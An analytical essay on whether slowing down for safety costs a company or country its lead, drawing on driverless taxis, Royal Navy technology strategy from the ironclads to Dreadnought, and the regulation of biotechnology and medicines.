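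Waymo may also have had better technology, which would explain both its safety record and its growth. In California in 2018, its test drivers had to take over about once every 11,000 miles, compared with once every 5,000 for Cruise. The comparison is rough because companies counted these events differently, but it suggests that Waymo was ahead years before Cruise's accident. Caution probably helped Waymo keep a lead that came from an early start and Alphabet's money. Waymo was also cautious mostly about when to let the public use its cars, and it kept developing the technology throughout.

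Tesla has taken more risks. It launched its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with employees in the cars, and later removed them from some. In September 2026 its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, began carrying passengers there. A day later the federal safety regulator said it was evaluating the launch (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counted eight crashes in about two months, but a crash rate can't be calculated without the number of miles driven.

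Tesla's own figures cover far too few miles to show whether its cars are less deadly than human drivers. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reported the company's claim in July. American roads have about one death for every 80 million miles driven. At three miles a ride, Waymo's passengers in California would cover 380,000 miles in about two and a half days. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, found that Tesla's taxi crashes were rising faster than its mileage.

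Chinese companies have grown without depending on the American market. Baidu's driverless taxis were giving 250,000 rides a week in October 2025. Cruise's accident did not slow the Chinese companies, so if an accident had stopped every American company, China would probably have gained.

### When an accident rewards a careful rival

A careful company can gain from a rival's accident only if people can tell who was at fault, which is harder when a human shares control. Drivers have died while using Tesla's driver-assistance system since 2016, but Tesla could argue that the drivers were responsible for watching the road. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the company partly liable for a death and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla remained the largest seller of electric cars in the United States throughout those years.

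The harm must also fall mainly on the company at fault. California suspended Cruise's permits but left Waymo's alone. In China, by contrast, the government called in about 60 carmakers the month after a Xiaomi car crashed and told them all to stop exaggerating what their driver-assistance systems could do. The crash, in March 2025, killed three students and came seconds after the driver had taken over from the system. The fear that followed Uber's accident in 2018 also affected careful companies. In surveys by the motoring association AAA, the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% to 73% after the accident.

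Finally, a careful company gains from a rival's accident only if it survives the accident and still has something to sell. After the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power, and their government closed the country's reactors, although none was of the Soviet type. Companies that built safer reactors lost the Italian market too. Some formal models of technology races go further and assume that one competitor's disaster ruins everyone.

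Whether a slower company gains by waiting can depend on whether an accident ruins only its faster rival or the whole market. Suppose the rival has a 30% chance of being ruined by an accident. The slower company would earn $100 million if it took over the rival's customers and $20 million if no accident happened, so waiting is worth $44 million on average. If half of all such accidents would destroy the whole market, leaving it with nothing, the average falls to $29 million. A company that could expect $40 million from rushing should therefore wait in the first case and rush in the second. It is unclear which case applies to AI developers, because the public may blame recent incidents with AI agents on one company or on all of them.

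After an accident, a country's lead also depends on whether the careful rival is domestic or foreign. When the Comet failed, airlines turned to American manufacturers, and Britain lost its lead. The United States still had a leading driverless taxi company after Cruise failed, Waymo, which was already operating in the same city.

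## When does a leader gain by holding a technology back?

A leader may have good reason to leave its best technology unused, because rivals can copy what they see. Leo Blanken, who studies defence policy, and the economist Jason Lepore made this argument in *Slowing Down to Keep the Lead in Military Technology* (2011). They built a mathematical model and compared it with the history of Britain's Royal Navy.

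### The model

Two states compete over several periods. Each has a capacity, the best level of military technology it could field, and in each period it chooses how much of that capacity to field. A state can raise its capacity by innovating, which multiplies it by a fixed factor called alpha, or by copying what its rival has fielded, whichever raises it more. The leader therefore faces a trade-off, because fielding more makes it stronger now but also gives its rival more to copy.

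Suppose that alpha is 1.2, the leader's capacity is 200 and the rival's is 100. The rival can reach 120 in the next period on its own. If the leader fields 200, the rival copies it and reaches 200. If the leader fields only 120, the rival gains nothing by copying it and stops at 120. The leader's capacity grows to 240 either way.

| | Leader fields everything | Leader holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Fielded in the first period | 200 against 100 | 120 against 100 |
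| Leader's advantage in the first period | 100 | 20 |
| Capacity in the second period | 240 against 200 | 240 against 120 |
| Leader's advantage if both then field everything | 40 | 120 |

Fielding less than 120 would weaken the leader for no benefit, since the rival will reach 120 alone. For the same reason, a leader with a capacity of 115 has nothing to gain by holding back. Blanken and Lepore prove that withholding is worthwhile only if the leader's capacity exceeds alpha times its rival's and the leader is patient enough.

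The leader's patience matters because holding back gives up strength now for strength later. In this example, the leader's advantages in the two periods add up to 140 under either policy, so holding back is better only if the second period counts for more than the first. The second period might count for more if it represents many years or if war is more likely then. If it counts double, the weighted total is 260 for holding back and 180 for fielding everything.

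Faster innovation weakens the case for withholding. If alpha were 1.5, the rival would reach 150 without help, so the leader could benefit only from hiding technology above that level. If alpha were 2, the leader would have no technology worth hiding.

The leader that holds back also has 80 points of hidden capacity, which it can field later if it needs to. But it has to use this reserve at some point, because a leader that always stayed 20% ahead of its rival and never fielded the rest would do worse than one that had fielded everything at the start. A hidden weapon also cannot deter a rival that does not know about it.

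Despite the title of the 2011 paper, the leader in the model never slows its development. Doing so would reduce what it could field later, and withholding the technology already denies the rival everything that slowing development would. *America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'* (2017), by Blanken, Lepore and the consultant Stephen Rodriguez, goes further and claims that it is sometimes better "to actually slow the pace of development". The model does not support that claim, and it leaves out accidents, which some other models of technology races include.

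### Letting France go first

For 200 years wooden battleships changed so slowly that a 40-year-old ship could still fight in the front line, as Nelson's *Victory* did at Trafalgar. Then, between 1852 and 1870, navies adopted steam engines, iron armour, iron hulls and much heavier guns. Britain had the largest fleet, so it had the most to lose whenever a new design made older ships obsolete. It also had the strongest shipbuilding industry.

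The naval historian Andrew Lambert, in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865* (1998), argues that Britain deliberately let France take the lead in armoured ships because it expected that it could outbuild France if necessary. By March 1858 the British had a design for a wooden ship with iron armour, but they did not want to start an arms race. That month France ordered three such ships, including the *Gloire*. Britain answered in May 1859 by ordering the *Warrior*, which had an iron hull and was larger and faster than the *Gloire*. The *Gloire* ran its trials in mid-1860, and the *Warrior* entered service about a year later.

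France could not keep up. In 1860 it ordered ten more armoured ships and nine floating batteries, as many as its industry could handle. In December 1861 Napoleon III's government gave up its power to raise extra money without consulting the legislature, and the shipbuilding programme slowed. France did not finish the ships it had ordered in 1860 until between 1865 and 1867.

But waiting made Britain vulnerable for a time. Armoured ships could attack its naval dockyards, whose guns were useless against them. In 1860 the French ambassador warned that France would destroy the dockyards unless Britain supported it in a dispute over what is now Romania. According to Andrew Lambert, the navy's relative weakness had already limited what Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, could do about Italy in 1859. Palmerston wanted to show that Britain would resist, but the Admiralty, which ran the navy, was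 not yet ready to rely on armoured ships. He turned to forts instead, at an estimated cost of £10–11 million.

Britain also bought some poor ships while catching up. The Admiralty was worried about cost and unsure whether the *Warrior* would work, so it ordered four smaller armoured ships. The first two were slower and less well protected than the *Gloire*, and the next two were little better.

This history fits the model only loosely. Britain was holding back only a design, and France did not need to copy it. French armoured batteries had already bombarded a Russian fort in 1855, during the Crimean War. British restraint therefore did little to slow France. Britain benefited mainly because it could put off replacing its wooden fleet and let France try the new type first. It also obtained detailed drawings of the French ships. A country with weaker industry could have waited just as long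 and then been unable to catch up.

### Discouraging the submarine

Submarines gave Britain a stronger reason to worry about imitation. A weak navy could use them cheaply against the surface ships with which Britain blockaded its enemies. In 1901 Sir Arthur Wilson, the admiral in charge of the navy's equipment, described the policy in an internal memorandum that Blanken quotes. Wilson wrote that the navy could not stop people from inventing submarines, but "we can avoid doing anything to encourage it". He recalled that experiments in about 1879 had shown that one design was practicable, and that the navy had then stopped encouraging the inventor. It had quietly dropped later designs too. He believed this had delayed the submarine by about 20 years.

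Technical problems would have held submarines back in the late nineteenth century whatever the Admiralty did. According to *BR 3043*, a history of the Royal Navy's submarines, nobody had a boat with real potential for war until about 1900. The *Resurgam*, built at Birkenhead in 1879, disappeared while its crew were ashore in Wales. In the 1880s the Swedish engineer Torsten Nordenfelt built boats that handled well near the surface but could not keep level when fully submerged. Even the French *Narval* of 1899 took at least 15 minutes to dive.

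The Admiralty also had little control over who built submarines. A shipyard at Barrow, in the north of England, built two of Nordenfelt's boats for Turkey in 1886 and another, which Russia bought, in 1887. France and the United States paid for their own experiments. British discouragement probably had little or no effect abroad.

In the model's terms, this was slower development, not withholding, because the Royal Navy had no better submarine in reserve. When it changed its mind, it bought a design by the American inventor John Holland, apparently before any of its officials had inspected a boat of that type (*BR 3043*). It ordered five from the British company Vickers in December 1900. That month, the Admiralty's spokesman replied "I cannot say" when a member of Parliament asked whether it had experimented or would experiment with submarines (Hansard, 1900).

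Britain lost little by starting late. Its first Holland boat began sea trials in April 1902, some months before the first American boat of the same design. By 1906 observers rated British submarines as equal to any in the world, and by 1914 Britain had more of them than Germany. According to *BR 3043*, the navy would probably not have got much further by doing its own experiments.

But Britain caught up quickly because an American company was willing to sell it the design and share later improvements. The Admiralty also came to depend on Vickers, which had a near-monopoly on building submarines in Britain until 1913 and fell behind with its orders. A country that stops its own research may find no foreign company willing to sell it the technology.

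The timing suggests that the policy ended because of France rather than Germany. The French had become enthusiastic about submarines as a weapon against Britain, and their 1901 budget provided for 23 more, while the German navy did not order its first submarine until 1905. Blanken instead links the end of the policy to the German naval laws of 1898 and 1900, which began a large expansion of Germany's fleet.

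He also suggests that German submarines in 1914 were cruder than they would have been if Britain had developed submarines earlier. No one can test this, though Germany could probably have learned as much from France as from Britain. Any delay that British policy achieved was over by the time Britain most needed it, in April 1917, when German submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of merchant shipping.

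Blanken and Lepore concede that there is little evidence of a consistent British policy of withholding. The documents on submarines are mixed. Nicholas Lambert's collection of official papers, *The Submarine Service, 1900-1918*, shows that some senior officers and civilians expected submarines to strengthen Britain's position. Wilson may have been describing a settled policy, or giving a strategic reason for what had mostly been a lack of interest in unreliable boats. His aim was to protect the value of Britain's surface fleet, and he did not mention safety.

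### Plunging

Admiral Sir John Fisher, the Royal Navy's professional head from 1904 to 1910, favoured a strategy he called plunging. In a 1912 letter, he advised Winston Churchill to put off each new ship until the last moment, when rivals had started theirs and could no longer change them, and then to answer with something 50% better.

Plunging works only for a country that builds faster than its rivals. Suppose a rival takes three years to build a battleship and Britain takes two. Britain can study the rival's ship for a year, start a better one, and finish at the same time. If the rival also takes two years and Britain still waits, Britain will finish a year after the rival.

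The best-known ship of Fisher's time was HMS *Dreadnought*, which the navy launched in February 1906 and had in service by December. It carried ten 12-inch guns, while earlier battleships usually carried four. It could fire eight of them to one side at once, and its turbines could sustain nearly 21 knots. Older battleships managed 15 to 18 knots and risked breaking down if they stayed at full speed for long.

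Blanken and Lepore interpret *Dreadnought* as the point when Britain stopped holding back. By then Germany could build ships nearly as fast as Britain, so Britain could no longer count on waiting for a rival to innovate and then outbuilding it. In the model, a leader whose advantage is that small should field everything it has.

Building times give this some support. *Dreadnought* took only about 14 months to build, but partly because the navy used guns and turrets meant for other ships. The next British ship of the type, *Bellerophon*, and the first German one, *Nassau*, each took about 26 months. Germany did not start *Nassau* until 1907, so the Admiralty could not have known these building times when it chose *Dreadnought*'s design in 1905.

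Historians disagree about whether Germany was the reason for building HMS Dreadnought. *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* (Ross, 2010) reviews the debate and offers a new explanation. Arthur Marder, whose work most later historians have either followed or attacked, thought that Fisher was responding to Germany. Jon Sumida stressed the limits on naval spending, and Charles Fairbanks the need to protect trade from fast French cruisers. Fisher wanted to replace several kinds of ship with one very fast, heavily armed type, later called the battlecruiser. The 1905–06 budget provided for only one battleship and four of these large cruisers, though the government later dropped one of the cruisers.

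Ross sees *Dreadnought* mainly as a demonstration of the technology Fisher wanted for his cruisers. Fisher may also have hoped that building it so quickly would make other countries hesitate. On this account, he was trying to change how the navy fought at a price Britain could afford, and Germany's shipyards had little influence on his decision. If so, the model's correct prediction would rest on a mistaken explanation.

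Fisher's writings are an unreliable guide to what he intended. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, calls him a skilful propagandist who cultivated his image, and his letter about plunging came six years after *Dreadnought*. In *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory* (2015), Matthew Seligmann criticises historians who dismiss official plans as smokescreens when the plans do not fit their theories. Only about 2% of the files the Admiralty registered survive, so it is easy to imagine that the lost files recorded a secret policy. Claims of a secret policy of withholding call for the same caution.

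### Did Dreadnought throw away Britain's lead?

Critics at the time complained that *Dreadnought* had made Britain's own fleet obsolete and allowed Germany to start level. Germany's naval minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, at first agreed and saw a "golden opportunity" because both navies were starting from "point zero", according to the historian Michael Epkenhans, whose finding is reported in Ferreiro's review of *The Dreadnought and the Edwardian Age*. Tirpitz later regretted taking the opportunity, as Britain outspent and outbuilt Germany.

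When war began in 1914, Britain had 29 of the new battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17, according to 1914-1918-online. It also had about 40 older battleships to Germany's 22. Britain had therefore rebuilt nearly all of its lead, with an advantage of 1.7 to 1 in new ships compared with about 1.8 to 1 in old ones.

Britain's annual spending on the navy rose from about £33 million in 1905–06 to nearly £49 million in 1913–14. *Dreadnought* caused part of this increase, because each new ship cost more than the old type and Britain had to buy a whole new fleet of them to stay ahead. But Germany was already expanding its fleet, and both countries would have kept building battleships without *Dreadnought*.

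The historian John Brooks argues in *Dreadnought* (2007) that Britain took this risk unnecessarily. Early in 1905 its position was strong and improving. Only the United States was working towards an all-big-gun battleship, and only slowly. Germany would not consider a design with more than four 11-inch guns until it heard about HMS *Dreadnought*. Brooks thinks Britain could safely have built improved versions of its existing ships and waited for another country to introduce a new type, as it had done in the 1850s.

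The American construction schedule makes his case plausible. The United States began building its first two ships of this type in December 1906 and completed them in early 1910. If Britain had started its first only then and had taken 26 months, it would have finished in early 1909, a year before the Americans. Britain might have taken longer without the experience of building *Dreadnought*, but it had that year to spare. It would then have kept the full value of its older fleet for about two more years.

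Ross replies that Brooks hardly mentions the battlecruisers. Once Fisher had ordered them, continuing to build slow battleships with few heavy guns made little sense, and the navy would have learned nothing new from it. This argument explains Fisher's choice better than it answers Brooks, because the battlecruisers revealed much of the same technology and Britain could have delayed them too.

Fisher's sudden move to *Dreadnought* imposed costs on Germany as well as Britain. Germany was still building five battleships of the older type, all outdated before they were finished or soon afterwards. It also had to widen the Kiel Canal, its route between the Baltic and the North Sea, to let larger ships through, and did not finish until 1914. Britain could bear the costs more easily because it had more money and did not also need a large army.

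If Brooks is right about what other navies were doing, Britain would have done better in 1905 to hold its best technology back for a few more years. That supports the model's logic but not its account of British policy, because Britain fielded the technology too early.

### Copying without deployment

Holding a technology back protects a lead only if rivals learn mostly from what the leader puts into service. Blanken suggests that the United States should have been slower with its F-22 and F-35 stealth fighters, which it developed in the 1990s when no other country could challenge its air force. He writes that China's J-31 fighter is probably based on stolen F-22 and F-35 technology.

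But the J-31 first flew in October 2012, and the first F-35 squadron was not ready for combat until July 2015, so China cannot have needed to see the F-35 in service to copy it. If spies took the designs from contractors' computers, keeping finished aircraft in hangars would not have helped. The United States would have needed better security, or it would have had to develop the aircraft later and risk being without them in an emergency.

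Copying may also help a rival less than it once did. Gilli and Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), contrast Germany, which built battleships comparable to *Dreadnought*, with China, which has struggled to match American fighters. They argue that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. The AI models that companies release to the public may be easier to copy than fighters, because a rival can train its own model on their answers.

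In the model, a rival can copy everything the leader fields within one period, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. In the example, the leader was 100 points ahead. If copying closes only a fifth of that gap, the rival reaches 120, the same level it would have reached by innovating, so the leader loses nothing by fielding all 200. If copying closes half the gap, the rival reaches 150, and the leader can gain by holding back, but much less than when the rival could reach 200.

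## Did slowing biotechnology and medicines for safety cost countries their industries?

Biologists and drug regulators have slowed work because they feared it would hurt people, whereas navies held back ships and submarines to protect their own advantage. The history of biotechnology and medicines is therefore a more direct test of whether slowing down for safety makes a country lose its position. American genetic engineering went through a pause and ended up ahead, while German companies started well in the same field but fell behind after years of delay.

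### The pause in genetic engineering

In 1973 American biologists found a way to join genes from different organisms and copy them in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus or genes for antibiotic resistance might escape and infect people. On 26 July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. Many protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Britain's Medical Research Council also told its own scientists to stop.

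The pause ended after seven months, in February 1975, when about 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, in California, and most agreed to resume work under strict rules. Low-risk experiments would need little more than good laboratory practice. The riskiest permitted ones would need sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab, and a few experiments would stay off limits. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia traces the 1976 guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's medical research, to this meeting.

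Harvard's plan for a special laboratory then alarmed people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium that covered only certain kinds of experiment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). The council later extended the moratorium by three months, and in February 1977 it passed an ordinance that let the work go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* describes how even the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had wanted a ban, voted for the ordinance.

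| Year | Restrictions | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Moratorium begins in July | Stanford applies for a patent on the technique |
| 1975 | Asilomar ends the moratorium in February | |
| 1976 | NIH guidelines in June, Cambridge pause in July | Investors and scientists found Genentech near San Francisco in April |
| 1977 | Cambridge ordinance in February | Genentech makes a human hormone in bacteria |
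| 1978 | NIH begins to relax its guidelines | Genentech makes human insulin, and scientists found Biogen in Geneva |
| 1981 | Cambridge extends its rules to manufacturing | |
| 1982 | | Biogen opens a laboratory in Cambridge, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves human insulin |

Insulin was the first genetically engineered product on the market (Dolata, 2008). The American drug company Eli Lilly, which had licensed Genentech's method, began testing it on patients in July 1980 and applied for approval in May 1982. The FDA approved it five months later. The official who led the review recalls in *Happy 43rd birthday, GMO insulin* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2025) that the agency already knew a great deal about insulins and about drugs made by microbes, so it saw no need for a new kind of review.

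The guidelines did affect which team won the race to make insulin. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to copy the natural human gene, which required the tightest containment. In 1978 the team flew to a British military laboratory at Porton Down to do the experiment, and found that it had copied a rat gene by mistake. Genentech had built its gene from chemicals, and the guidelines were less strict about artificial genes. But both teams were American, so the rules did not affect the country's lead.

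That lead lasted. In a sample of patents from 1987 to 1996, the European Commission found that inventors in the United States held 45.4% of biotechnology patents and inventors in Europe 36.5%. Across the whole chemical industry, Europe led by 44.8% to 34.5%. The United States also had more research money, more venture capital and many of the best molecular biologists, so it would probably have led even without a pause. The moratorium seems to have done the American industry almost no harm, but that doesn't show that it helped.

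### Did the ordinance attract companies?

Some people go further and credit the Cambridge ordinance with building the city's biotechnology industry. When Biogen was planning its laboratory, one of its lawyers told The Harvard Crimson (1980) that there was "a degree of predictability in dealing with Cambridge". He said the city could have banned the work or left it alone, but had chosen rules that Biogen already followed. Phillip Sharp, an MIT biologist who helped found the company, still held this view in GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026). The historian Robin Scheffler similarly argues in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* that local rules gave companies certainty.

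The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported that the new rules would subject large plants to annual inspections and make companies pay for the enforcement staff. Biogen came anyway. At the opening, Vellucci announced that he had "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes", according to *From Controversy to Cure*.

But Biogen had another good reason to choose Cambridge, since Sharp worked at MIT and Gilbert, another founder, at Harvard. Its lawyer was also speaking to a local newspaper when the company needed the city's goodwill. Genentech did just as well in a town without such an ordinance. The dispute also drove some people away. Gizmodo reports that the Harvard biologist Tom Maniatis, who later developed important methods for isolating genes, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York. Predictable rules may have helped Cambridge compete with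 other American cities, but the industry would have stayed in the United States whichever city won.

### British and French medicines

Medicines provide a longer test because governments have regulated them for decades. In *Implicit Industrial Policy* (1994), the economist L. G. Thomas asked why Britain had built a far stronger drug industry than France. After doctors discovered in the early 1960s that thalidomide, a German sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Britain set up a committee in 1963 to review the safety of new drugs before companies sold them. It also let foreign companies compete and allowed companies that did more research to earn higher profits. Thomas argues that weak British companies could not survive these policies, and that the survivors learned to make drugs they could sell anywhere. France kept prices low, favoured local producers and set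 lower standards for new drugs, and its companies made many minor products that sold mainly in France.

British drug companies became strong exporters. *Second Pharmacological Revolution* (Wells, 1983) put the industry's net contribution to Britain's trade at £570 million in 1981, second only to that of machinery makers. *National Institutional Frameworks and High-Technology Innovation in Germany* (Casper, 1999) reports that British companies had 14.6% of the American drug market and German companies 4.6%. German companies introduced 67 new drugs between 1981 and 1990 and British companies only 28, but more of the British drugs became big sellers.

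Safety rules may not explain Britain's success, because Britain combined them with competition and rewards for research. Casper instead attributes it to British companies' better access to biotechnology start-ups. Glaxo, the biggest British success, fits this explanation poorly. It rose from 17th in the world in 1983 to first in 1995, largely because of Zantac, an ulcer drug that its chemists developed by conventional methods.

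British rules were also looser than American ones, though stricter than French ones. Until 1971 Britain did not require companies to prove that a drug worked. The United States had required this since 1962, and economists studying the American rules used Britain as their example of a lenient country.

### The American drug lag

The American law of 1962 also gave the FDA control over tests on people and ended automatic approval for new drugs that the agency did not object to within 60 days. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, reports that companies introduced 233 new compounds in the United States between 1957 and 1961, and 76 between 1967 and 1971. It also reports that the average approval time rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967.

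William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, called the result a drug lag. He compared Britain and the United States in several areas of medicine between 1962 and 1971, and found that new drugs available only in Britain outnumbered those available only in the United States by nearly four to one. The economist Sam Peltzman used figures from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced under the old law. He attributed the entire shortfall from that prediction to the new law.

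Peltzman's method counts the effects of other changes after 1962 as effects of the law. Thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, better science had made safety tests more thorough and expensive, and researchers may already have found the easiest drugs. The FDA first answered that most of the missing drugs were unimportant, but Peltzman found that under 10% of new compounds had been ineffective before 1962. However, an official review of older medicines judged almost a third of more than 3,000 products ineffective, though it included many mixtures and variants that Peltzman did not count.

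Grabowski and his colleagues tried to separate these causes by using Britain as a control. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a sixth in the United States and about a third in Britain. If the British fall reflects everything except the American law, the law roughly halved what a research dollar produced. In a fuller analysis, they estimate that the law raised the cost of a new drug by a factor of between 1.8 and 2.3, which was more than a third of the total rise. They regard this as conservative, because Britain had tightened its own rules a little and British companies also had to satisfy the FDA to sell in America.

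One of these three economists was the same L. G. Thomas who later praised the effects of British strictness. The two findings are compatible, because a safety rule can double the cost of each new drug and still leave a country's companies ahead, as long as their competitors have to meet it too. In another study, from 1990, Thomas found that the American rules badly hurt research at small companies, while large ones made up much of their loss because they faced less competition.

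American drug companies had an "indisputable lead" at the end of the twentieth century, according to the National Academies. They also had generous public research funding and a home market where they could set their own prices, so the strict rules may have held them back without ending their lead. Much of the harm from the drug lag fell on American patients, who had to wait for medicines already available in Britain.

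### Can strict rules pay for themselves?

In 1991, the management scholar Michael Porter made a general version of Thomas's argument and applied it to environmental rules. According to the Porter hypothesis, well-designed rules can spur companies to innovate so much that the gains cover the cost of complying. Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that pollution is often a sign of waste, and that a rule can make managers look for savings they have missed. Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied that companies rarely overlook easy ways to save money. They cited a government survey in which American companies reported savings of less than 2% of what they spent on controlling pollution.

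Later reviews support only part of the hypothesis. In *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013), Stefan Ambec and colleagues found fairly clear evidence that environmental rules lead to more innovation, but mixed evidence that they make companies more competitive. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded in 2017 that the new inventions do not seem to cover the costs of the rules, though they found that strict rules had done little harm to trade or employment. Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb combined 103 studies in 2018 and found that most estimates were not statistically significant, and that positive effects were more common for countries and regions than for individual companies.

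That last result fits Thomas's account of the British drug industry, in which Britain gained although some of its companies failed. But pollution controls usually add a small amount to the cost of a product already on sale. A rule that keeps a product off the market for years is a heavier burden, so these reviews are a poor guide to its effects.

### Hoechst's insulin plant

In the early 1980s, German companies and researchers applied for more biotechnology patents per head than Americans did, according to *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and L. G. Thomas, 2009). Hoechst, a large chemical company in Frankfurt, planned to make human insulin with genetically modified bacteria.

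In 1985 the Green Party joined the government of the state of Hesse, and its environment ministry blocked Hoechst's permits. A later government restored them. Officials then approved the second stage of the plant but reversed their decision after several hundred people objected (The Scientist, *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany*). In November 1989 a Hesse court ordered construction to stop because parliament had never specifically allowed such plants (Los Angeles Times, *P.M. Briefing*). Parliament passed a law in 1990 and relaxed it in 1993. Hoechst received approval for a $66.8 million plant in June 1994 (The Pharma Letter, *Hoechst Go-Ahead for Gentech Plant*). By then, Americans had been able to buy Lilly's insulin for more than 11 years, and German patients could also buy genetically engineered medicines if they were made abroad.

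A drug company executive told Weber and his colleagues that overspending a development budget by 50% cuts a drug's total return by about 10%, while launching a year late cuts it by 30%. If each further year of delay cut the remaining return by another 30%, a drug launched four years late would earn about a quarter of its original return.

Hoechst's board decided in 1988 to make its future biotechnology investments outside Germany. That year Bayer set up production in Berkeley, California, and BASF chose the Boston area for its main research centre. A BASF manager blamed "the nasty situation" in German public opinion, Leff reported. A Bayer plant that the Greens had opposed went to the United States with 1,300 jobs, according to The Scientist's *Germany's biotechnology industry takes off*. Moving abroad separated the biotechnologists from colleagues who knew how to develop and sell drugs.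 The companies had not foreseen this problem, Klaus Weber told Kellogg Insight in *The Fall of German Biotech* (2011).

### How much of the German loss came from the restrictions?

Some German companies did well despite the opposition. Boehringer Mannheim, Boehringer Ingelheim, Hoechst and Bayer were all early in biotechnology, but only the two Boehringers launched a series of new products in the 1990s. They worked mainly in conservative states, where activists were weaker. Boehringer Mannheim got permission to expand its Bavarian plant within a few months, while Hoechst waited more than four years for permission in Frankfurt. The Boehringers also specialised in medicines. Hoechst and Bayer sold chemicals as well, so their managers could invest in something less controversial.

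This comparison suggests that opposition harmed only the companies that faced long delays and had an easy alternative. It includes too few companies to separate the effects of those two conditions. Weber and his colleagues also stress that most of the damage came before Germany had a law on genetic engineering. The lack of settled rules hurt the companies, and the activists considered the eventual law a defeat.

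Germany had other weaknesses. Casper points out that it had almost no biotechnology start-ups in the 1980s, because investors had no suitable stock market for selling their shares and scientists found it hard to move between companies. After the government began to subsidise start-ups in the mid-1990s, several hundred appeared. The law had also become less strict by then, so either change could explain the boom.

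The European Commission's patent figures also suggest that opposition was only part of the problem. The Commission's index runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when a country's share of biotechnology patents exceeds its share of all chemical patents. Germany scored −0.31, but Italy, which had no comparable fight over insulin, scored −0.24. Countries with large traditional chemical industries tended to score low. German inventors also did not leave in large numbers, since German companies still made more than 70% of their patented biotechnology inventions at home.

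Denmark had the second-highest score in Europe, at 0.41, although in 1986 it had passed the world's first national law on genetic engineering. The law was strict, but it set out how companies could get permission. The Danish company Novo was selling genetically engineered insulin by the end of the 1980s and later became one of the world's largest producers. Denmark had a long tradition of brewing and enzyme-making, so its success may owe little to the law. Still, Denmark is poor evidence that strict rules drive the industry out.

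Even Frankfurt eventually got its insulin industry. About 4,000 people at the old Hoechst site work directly or indirectly on insulin, and in 2024 Sanofi, which now owns the site, announced a new €1.3 billion insulin plant there, according to CHEManager's *Sanofi investiert in hochmoderne Insulinproduktionsanlage in Frankfurt* (2024). But Sanofi is French, and Hoechst gave up its independence in a merger in the late 1990s, for reasons that went well beyond insulin.

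### Europe's halt on modified crops

Between October 1998 and May 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops. Several governments had refused to accept any until it introduced stricter rules on labelling crops and tracing them through the food supply. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes the technology, estimates that the world's area of modified crops grew from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004. In 2004 the United States had nearly 48 million hectares and the European Union had about 60,000, almost all planted in Spain with maize approved before the halt.

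Research suffered too. Companies and universities must notify the authorities before they test a genetically modified crop outdoors, and a survey for the European Commission found that these notifications fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001. National policy also affected German plant breeders. In GMWatch's *Seven years lost for genetic engineering* (2005), the director of one seed company complained that German rules went well beyond what the European Union required.

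The halt explains only part of the gap. European supermarkets began removing modified ingredients from their own products in 1998 and 1999 because customers did not want them. When approvals resumed in 2004, most were for imports, and farmers planted little more than before. The area planted with modified crops in Europe peaked in about 2013 at only about 150,000 hectares. Europe also grows relatively little soya and cotton, two of the main modified crops. Without the halt, Europe would probably have kept more of its researchers but still planted far less of these crops than America.

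European companies could later buy some of what they had not developed. In 2018, the German company Bayer paid about $63 billion for Monsanto, the American leader in genetically modified seeds. Bayer gained control of the technology, but most of the crops and much of the research were still in America.

### Length, certainty and rivals

| Restriction | Length of delay | Was the end in sight? | Did rivals face it too? | What happened to the industry |
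|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on recombinant DNA | 7 months | Yes, the letter called for a conference early in 1975 | Yes | The United States kept its lead |
| Cambridge pause | 7 months | Largely, though the council extended it once | No | Companies came to Cambridge |
| American drug law of 1962 | About 20 extra months for each approval by 1967 | The rules were permanent, but companies knew what to prove | Yes, if they sold in America | The United States kept its lead |
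| Hoechst's insulin plant | About a decade | No, officials and courts kept reversing decisions | No | Hoechst and Bayer lost their early position |
| European halt on new crops | Nearly 6 years | No | No | Planting and much research went elsewhere |

The two restrictions that coincided with clear losses were long, open-ended and unilateral, so the table alone can't show which of these features did the harm. Boehringer Mannheim and Denmark provide a little more evidence. Both competed with American companies that were free to go ahead, and both did well where permission was quick or the procedure was clear. A country can therefore act alone without losing its industry. Uncertainty about how long companies will have to wait seems more dangerous, because it gives them a reason to move their investment, and they may not bring it back.

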